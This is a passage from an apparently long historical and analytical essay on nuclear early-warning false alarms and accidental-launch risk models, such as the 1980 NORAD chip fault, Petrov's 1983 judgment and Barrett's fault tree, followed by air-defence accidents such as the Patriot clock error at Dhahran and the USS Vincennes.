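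A chip in the multiplexer then began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so a screen might show 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020, and different command posts saw different numbers. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one faulty output could have produced the whole pattern. The outgoing messages had no check that would have caught the error. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what their computers were sending out.

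The fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when false numbers showed for six seconds and nobody acted on them. It returned on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's report with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter on 7 June.

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles |
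| 18 seconds | The number jumps, reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 minutes | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| Soon afterwards | The duty officer raises this to a Threat Assessment Conference |
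| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers suspected an error almost from the start. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers fit no plausible plan of attack, and the command posts disagreed. The duty officer at the Pentagon raised the level of the conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedures for the higher level, Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Budura (1980) adds in a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, that Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles during the alarm. A busy officer could have taken this report as independent confirmation.

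The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from the June 1980 alarm. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to report that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 guide places the calls in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association places them on 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200.

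NORAD left its computers in the same configuration, hoping that the fault would recur and engineers could trace its source. It also installed software to intercept false messages. The fault recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m. The software failed to intercept the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD reported within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. As in November, engineers had been investigating a problem on equipment that the country was relying on for warning.

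Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip but never reproduced the failure in testing. Laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The chip remains the best explanation, since all three alarms came through the same equipment and stopped when NORAD bypassed it. GAO rightly put more weight on the lack of software checks. Chips occasionally fail in any large installation, but a failed chip can cause a false attack warning only if nothing checks the message before it is sent.

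### The repairs and their limits

NORAD first switched to a backup computer that avoided the multiplexer. It then changed the format of the test messages to leave out the number of missiles, so that a similar fault could not turn one into a warning. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to others, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

Engineers also added two kinds of error check. For a parity check, the sending computer adds one bit to each group of bits so that the number of ones is always even. If a fault changes one bit, the count of ones becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message. A cyclic redundancy check uses a form of division. The sender divides the whole message by a fixed number and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the calculation. With a 16-bit remainder, a common length, about one in 65,536 random messages would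 pass.

Neither check can detect a corrupted number if the computer calculates the check after the corruption, because the check will then match the false number. NORAD therefore added programs that tracked each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input.

Strategic Air Command also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Brown explained that this followed from keeping them on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s some armed bombers were always in the air, but crews waiting at a base had to react to every warning, however doubtful, or risk losing their aircraft. Under the new rule, the command would normally wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in its system or the sensors' direct data showed an attack. This reduces needless alerts, but if a submarine missile takes ten minutes to arrive, each minute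 of checking uses up a tenth of the time available for getting the bombers away.

Officials and critics drew different conclusions from the two alarms. Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the machines' errors. Brown also trusted "human safeguards". Scott Sagan objected that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator and overlooked the design that had let a small fault spread. He also thought officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. There is evidence for both views. NORAD launched no fighters in June, so it had learned something since November, but it failed to prevent the same fault from recurring three days later.

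Repeated false alarms could also lead officers to ignore a real one, which Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after staff at the command posts had recognised the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began amid false data.

Officers found it much harder to filter out false computer data at the lowest level than odd sensor readings. Of about 3,850 conferences in the 18 months the senators covered, two that arose from sensor readings led to a Threat Assessment Conference, or about one in 1,900. The declassified papers show six occasions between November 1979 and June 1980 when equipment or operators introduced false data, and two of these led to a Threat Assessment Conference. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because NORAD was not recording minor computer errors. Even so, routine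 practice at judging sensor readings had done little to prepare officers for a display of data that did not come from sensors.

GAO told Congress in 1985 that false reports had "not stopped", though NORAD had dealt with known causes. A year later, GAO found that NORAD's computers and those at the other main command posts still did not process and display data identically. Two posts could therefore show different sizes for the same attack even when every computer worked as designed.

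### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The signals went to a control centre south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, and that he had doubts about the recently introduced system. Soviet radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected none.

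The Soviet warning satellites followed elongated orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space instead of the bright Earth. Investigators concluded that the Sun, the satellite and some high clouds had lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds into the sensor, and that the software had classified the glints as launches. The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, which viewed the same area from another angle and could serve as a check.

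Petrov, the officer who doubted the warning, had no authority over a launch, and by Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure, the leadership would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes too far in stating that only he stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. His judgment still mattered because it affected what those leaders heard in a very tense year. Three and a half weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

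### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it and could not rule out that it was a missile from an American submarine. Firing a single missile first made some military sense, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack.

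The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects a Russian president to his commanders. The operators kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia. It fell near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

The radar had worked properly, and Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance. The notice went to Moscow but never reached the radar crews. Similarly, nobody had told the operators at Moorestown about a Titan test in October 1962. Analysts disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the warning. Some Western analysts treat the incident as the closest call since the Cold War, while others suspect that Yeltsin played up the use of his nuclear briefcase for political effect.

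In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce the risk of false alarms by sharing data on launches through a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

### What is still secret

The American record is by far the fullest, but it came out slowly. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the papers in 2012. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the release of the Mount Hebo memos, more than 40 years after the event. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on the June repairs, stayed partly secret until an appeals panel declassified it in January 2025. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts, but no yearly counts after 1984 are available.

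Much less is known about false alarms in other countries, but this is not evidence that their systems have worked better. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published a series like NORAD's, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and a few documents. China has built its own warning satellites and radars but has disclosed almost nothing about false alarms, and little is public about false alarms in other nuclear powers.

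| Date | Source of the false alarm | Military response | What exposed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | High alert, in popular accounts | Officers' doubts about an attack while Khrushchev was in New York | Processing that rejects lunar echoes |
| 3 October 1979 | Probably a rocket body falling from orbit | Threat Assessment Conference | No second radar track, no impact | Newer radar |
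| 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live system | Fighters and the president's command aircraft in the air | Direct data from sensors | Separate test centre |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet training launch with an uncertain track | Higher bomber readiness, command aircraft taxiing | Further tracking | None needed |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip, no check on messages | Bomber engines started; on 3 June, a command aircraft in the air | No sensor detections, inconsistent numbers | New message format, error checks, new alert rules |
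| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Report to superiors | Petrov's judgment, then no radar detections | Satellites with another viewing angle |
| 25 January 1995 | Research rocket | Activation of Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase | Further tracking | Better notification of launches |

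## What an alarm or a near miss says about the odds

An officer cannot dismiss a new warning of a missile attack just because every publicly known such warning has been false. The new warning's credibility depends on how often the sensors raise false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand. The record also raises the wider question of how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch one day.

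### One alarm and Bayes' rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, because days without an attack are so much more common than days with one.

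Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. Let a be the chance of an attack before the alarm, known as the prior, d the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and f the chance of a false alarm. Then

P(attack, given an alarm) = d × a / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. The odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by d/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 990, so odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 101.

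Raising a sensor's alarm threshold increases this ratio. For the earlier example of a sensor that scores harmless events at 0 on average and real launches at 4, the ratio is 43 with the threshold at 2 and about 620 at 3. At 4 it is about 16,000, but the sensor then misses half of all launches. If only one event in 100,000 is a launch, an alarm with the threshold at 4 still has only a 14 per cent chance of being real.

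How sure a leader should be before responding depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, M the harm from failing to respond to a real attack, and F the harm from responding to a false one. Responding makes sense only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If starting a war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, p must be above 99 per cent. A country whose submarines can retaliate later loses less by waiting, so it should require stronger evidence than a country that expects to lose its whole force.

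### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first. The table shows how its report changes the chance that an attack is under way.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% |
| Both report one, and their errors are independent | 91% |
| Both report one, and 5% of false alarms have a cause shared by both | 16% |
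| One reports an attack and the other, though working, does not | 0.01% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days, but with a β of 5 per cent they do so about once in 20,000 days.

The last row corresponds to the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when officers found that sensors had not detected the missiles shown on their screens. A second sensor's failure to detect missiles is strong evidence of a false alarm only if it has had time to detect them. Petrov had to judge the satellite's warning before Soviet radars could confirm or contradict it.

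### The same alarm in a crisis

A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor is about 50 per cent likely to be real. If the chance is one in 100, the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. An officer is right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but the probability that it is real depends heavily on a prior that nobody can measure.

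Estimates from the Cuban missile crisis show how widely priors can differ. Hellman's 2021 book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes two of them. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If we very crudely treat both figures as the chance of a Soviet missile attack, spread evenly over 13 days, an alarm from the hypothetical sensor would have a 43 per cent chance of being real with Bundy's figure and a 97 per cent chance with Kennedy's lower figure.

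A crisis can also make false alarms more frequent, as it did in October 1962, when the air force hurriedly turned radars towards Cuba. If false alarms become ten times as common and the prior probability of an attack is one in 1,000, a single alarm is about 9 per cent likely to be real. Someone who allows for the greater danger of attack but forgets the extra false alarms would put the chance at 50 per cent.

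NORAD's Cold War procedure made this problem worse. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one sensor's false alarm would be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

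### Sixty-six years without a launch

No false alarm has led to a launch in the roughly 66 years since the Thule radar detected the Moon. If the yearly chance of such a launch was constant, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/66, or about 4.5 per cent a year.

| Yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | Chance of 66 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 3% | 13% |
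| 4.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The record is strong evidence against a rate of 10 per cent a year. It barely helps distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, because 66 clean years are less than twice as likely at the lower rate.

The yearly chance almost certainly varied. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk of nuclear war from 1955 to 2021, though it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. The bound therefore applies only to the average yearly chance.

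### Learning from partial failures

Analysts try to learn more from the record by studying events that went part of the way to disaster. Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed ten to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. Engineers could have estimated the danger beforehand by multiplying the frequency of tyre failures by the chance of each later step, using data from other aircraft where there was none for the Concorde.

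In an early model of accidental nuclear war described by Marsh, Sennott and Crissey assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers could not resolve a possible threat before the launch deadline. Marsh objected that this ignored the people who decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues included those people by adding the chance that leaders would choose to launch.

Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that could cause it. For each kind of alarm i, they multiply its yearly rate xᵢ by the chances pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on that each check fails. Adding the results gives the yearly rate of mistaken launches:

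λ = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

One of the checks is whether officers can resolve an alarm before leaders must decide. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). This formula assumes that an unresolved alarm is equally likely to be resolved in the next minute, however long it has already lasted.

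A simplified example shows how the steps combine. In the median year from 1977 to 1983, American officers held 149 conferences on possible threats. If a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year and lasts three weeks, an average of 0.17 such conferences a year would fall within a crisis. If officers need five minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have ten minutes to decide, about 14 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved when the time ran out. If leaders launched in one in ten of those cases, the risk for one country would be about 0.23 per cent a year. If the apparent attack came from a nearby submarine and left no time to resolve the alarm, the risk would be about 1.7 per cent a year.

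### The results of Barrett and colleagues

Barrett and colleagues used a computer to draw 10,000 sets of input values from ranges like these, which come from the preprint of their article.

| Input | Range | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
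| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Russian decision time for an apparent ICBM attack, if two kinds of sensor must agree | 2 to 20 minutes | Earlier published estimates |

They did not know whether leaders would ever believe a warning that came outside a crisis, so they ran the model under both assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
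|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the individual figures. They write that some inputs are probably too high, but that the model also leaves out many ways a war could start. They also applied NORAD's figures, already 30 years old, to both countries.

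The least certain input is the chance that leaders would launch after a false alarm had passed every earlier check. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case that had gone that far, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For a check with no known failures, they first assumed that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then updated this with the number of times the check had worked. After n successes, the average estimate of the failure probability is 1/(n + 2), which is one in three after one success and one in eight after six. A one in three chance that a president would launch is a very strong claim to base on one case, and Barrett and colleagues concede that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

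The same formula limits what a count of near misses can add. If k near misses occurred in T years and none led to a launch, the estimated yearly rate is

(k/T) × 1/(k + 2)

Over 66 years, one near miss gives an estimated risk of 0.5 per cent a year, ten give 1.3 per cent and 100 give 1.5 per cent. Each extra near miss raises the estimated frequency of dangerous alarms but is also another case in which the checks worked, so the two effects nearly cancel. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in their model, where halving the rate of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than half. Estimates close to 1 per cent a year may therefore depend more on the length of the record and the starting assumption than on anything known about the incidents.

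The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because leaders would have longer to decide. Taking both forces off alert half the time would instead cut the risk roughly in half. These comparisons can hold even if the 0.9 per cent is wrong, but only if the model includes the main routes to a mistaken launch. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a country could exploit the expectation that submarines will stay far away to launch a surprise attack from close range.

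### Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year

Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes, including deliberate escalation. In 2008, he estimated a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent yearly chance of full-scale war from a single way that deterrence could fail. He later adopted a simpler method that estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten.

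In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Hellman rejects a 10 per cent annual risk of nuclear war because the chance of getting through 60 years at that rate is below one in 500. He rejects 0.1 per cent because it would allow current policies to continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. In the later chapter, he adds that one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 66 years would mean about 15 in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent, with a range of about 0.3 to 3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, someone who lives for 85 years has a 57 per cent chance of experiencing a nuclear war.

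Statistics support the upper limit, but the lower one depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each such crisis had a one in three chance of leading to war, which was Kennedy's lower figure, 15 of them would almost certainly include a war. With Bundy's figure of one in 100, the chance would be only 14 per cent. Hellman replies that Bundy and his colleagues did not know all the dangers at the time, such as the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons already in Cuba. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure is too low, but it is not enough to work out the correct one.

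Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led Hellman to raise his estimate of the risk of nuclear war sharply. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1.2 to 17 per cent a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance of getting through four years without a nuclear war is about even, so a few years without one could neither confirm nor refute his estimate.

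In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) questions the validity of the existing estimates because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. That is a fair criticism of the 1 per cent figure. However, the models show which judgments matter most, especially those about how often crises occur, how long leaders have to decide, and what they would do if an alarm remained unresolved.

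### Working checks or good luck

In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions, and he rejected the view that the world had survived by luck. Borning had doubts about warning computers, but he judged that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 and 1980.

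Sagan saw more luck in the American record. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion from 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, arguing that individuals prevented the use of nuclear weapons on several occasions, often by disobeying procedure. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) contrasts this reading of the record with Tertrais's.

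The alarms of 1979 and 1980 give some support to both views. In October 1979, a Pentagon duty officer did not call the urgent conference his instructions strictly required. In the two larger alarms that followed, officers used the direct sensor data as intended. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the probability of inadvertent use is above zero and higher than most people had thought. Even if they are right, the yearly risk could be 1 per cent or one in 10,000.

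An incident during the Cuban missile crisis is harder to classify. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly told his crew to prepare the torpedo, but another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead. Scouras notes that Soviet procedure required three officers to consent. That rule gave Arkhipov the power to stop the attack, which supports Tertrais, but the outcome also depended on how one exhausted crew behaved that day, which supports Lewis and colleagues. Hellman suggests that the torpedo had about a 25 per cent chance of being used, partly because one of the two officers wanted to use it, but a single disagreement cannot establish such a figure.

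### Whether the checks fail together

Both sides can accept that the checks usually work, but they disagree about how often all of them would fail on the same alarm. Suppose four officers must each fail to recognise a false alarm before it leads to a launch. On 99 per cent of alarms, each has a one in 20 chance of failing. On the other 1 per cent, which come in a crisis, each has a one in two chance. An analyst who multiplied the officers' average failure rates would expect all four to fail once in 113,000 alarms. The true rate would be about once in 1,600, and 99 per cent of those failures would occur in a crisis. Fear and a shared expectation of attack make the officers more likely to fail together, much as hard inputs do with separately written programs.

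In this example, hundreds of correctly handled alarms in calm times would provide almost no evidence about the main danger. The real record also contains few alarms at the higher levels. Six false alarms reached a Threat Assessment Conference between 1977 and 1983. None went further, but with only six cases, the chance of failure could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Commanders may also remove some checks in a crisis. On the same day as the submarine incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, wrote that each pilot's discipline was the only remaining control over those weapons. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2, so the incident did not test that discipline.

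Tertrais's case is strongest for false alarms in calm times, when officers have repeatedly recognised errors and leaders have little reason to expect an attack. It is weaker for crises, because there have been few of them and the danger in each is disputed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about proxy wars, attributing the absence of direct war between the great powers during the Cold War to successful, sometimes barely successful, management of a high risk. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on overconfidence in managing nuclear crises, says that believing the checks always work can add to the danger.

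### What secrecy and survival leave out

Secrecy makes the list of near misses incomplete. Bennett, a political scientist writing in the book that Scouras edited, expects the true number to be higher than the public one. The submarine incident became widely known only in 2002, 40 years after it happened. But newly disclosed incidents do not necessarily raise the estimated risk. A hundred more alarms that officers dismissed within a minute would strengthen the case that the checks work, while one that nearly ended in a launch would weaken it considerably. The public list also tends to favour frightening incidents, as Sagan's collection did.

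Survival may bias the record too. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone who might study it, historians could only ever find a record without one, whether the risk had been high or low. Some people conclude that the absence of such a war is no evidence of safety. Others reply that a high risk would have made our survival less likely, so the record should count as evidence in the usual way. Any bias is only partial, because many people would probably survive even a large nuclear war. Plenty of historians would survive a single mistaken launch or a limited exchange, so the absence of either is evidence that such events are not very frequent.

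## Air defences that fired at the wrong target or did not fire

Nobody can check an estimate of how often a false alarm would lead to a nuclear launch, because no false alarm ever has. Air-defence weapons are used more often, and accidents with them have killed people and led to official inquiries. The five accidents below include one in which a battery did not fire and others in which ships and batteries shot down aircraft they should not have fired on.

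| Accident | Control of firing | What went wrong | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991 | Software had to track a missile before the battery could fire | A clock error grew with running time | Software fault |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Captain's order | The crew misread correct data about an airliner | Crew mistakes under stress |
| Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003 | Crew's decision, within about a minute in one case | The system misidentified friendly aircraft | Poor identification equipment, too little operator control |
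| South African gun, 2007 | Gun crew, in manual mode | The gun swung sideways and fired along its own line | Mechanical failure |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain's order | The crew took returning jets for missiles | Imprudent decision, preventable at several levels |

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers, nearly a fifth of all the Americans killed in action in that war. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

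When a Patriot radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time between radar pulses to predict where it will be a moment later. The computer then examines only the range gate, a small region of sky around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100…), just as a third never ends in decimal. The computer kept 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that this made the stored value too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so the total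 error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO listed how far this would move the range gate away from a Scud.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target once the shift reached about 137 metres.

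Skeel noticed that rounding alone does not explain the failure. The computer needed only the time between two pulses, and if it had shortened both clock readings by the same proportion, the errors would almost have cancelled, leaving a one-second interval wrong by a millionth of a second. But when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion of clock time in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a shortened reading from an accurate one, so after 100 hours, every interval it calculated this way was 0.34 seconds too long.

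Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would move every few hours to avoid detection. Switching it off and on again for each move reset the clock to zero before the error could grow. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, long enough for the error to disable the base's defence. A restart would have removed the error and took only 60 to 90 seconds.

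On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army had Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach that limit after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). The officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

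GAO, whose staff checked the program itself, presents the clock error as the cause. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) reports that Army investigators considered it the most likely explanation but thought nobody would ever know for sure. Better records might have settled the matter, but the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had declined to attach external ones because they feared this would shut the system down. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a working clock might not have saved the barracks.

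### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people aboard.

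The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that could automate most steps from tracking to firing. The system's data on Iran Air Flight 655 were correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found the crew had misinterpreted the data on altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The endorsements attached to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved the findings and withdrew the censure of one officer.

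Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain's decision, saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Under that standard, a crew that knows little about an approaching aircraft has a reason to fire at it.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) reviews several explanations for the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so to tell, operators had to compare readings from different times while fighting a battle. Someone may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

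A third explanation involves the numbers that Aegis gave to radar tracks. The airliner's track was originally numbered 4474. The computer may then have automatically switched it to 4131, a number entered by another American ship, and reused 4474 for a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received correct data on the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. If this happened, it is only partly true that the sensors worked and the crew misread them, because nothing alerted the crew to the change of number.

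### Patriots against allied aircraft

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot was supposed to recognise allied aircraft by identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a radio challenge with a coded reply. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the battles in 2005. According to Ding, the board found that the IFF equipment had performed poorly, as it already had in exercises, and was "puzzled" that no one had properly fixed the problem. The board recommended giving operators more control over firing.

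The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. They could do little in that time to check the system's output. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. The F/A-18 case involved a different problem. When several Patriot radars close together follow one aircraft, their pulses can combine to produce a false ballistic missile track.

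The three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. The share does not measure how dangerous it was to fly near a Patriot, which depends on how many friendly aircraft passed through its coverage unharmed. If thousands did, a quarter of all engagements could have been mistakes even with a very low error rate per flight.

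### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a line at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung fully to the left and fired along the line. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

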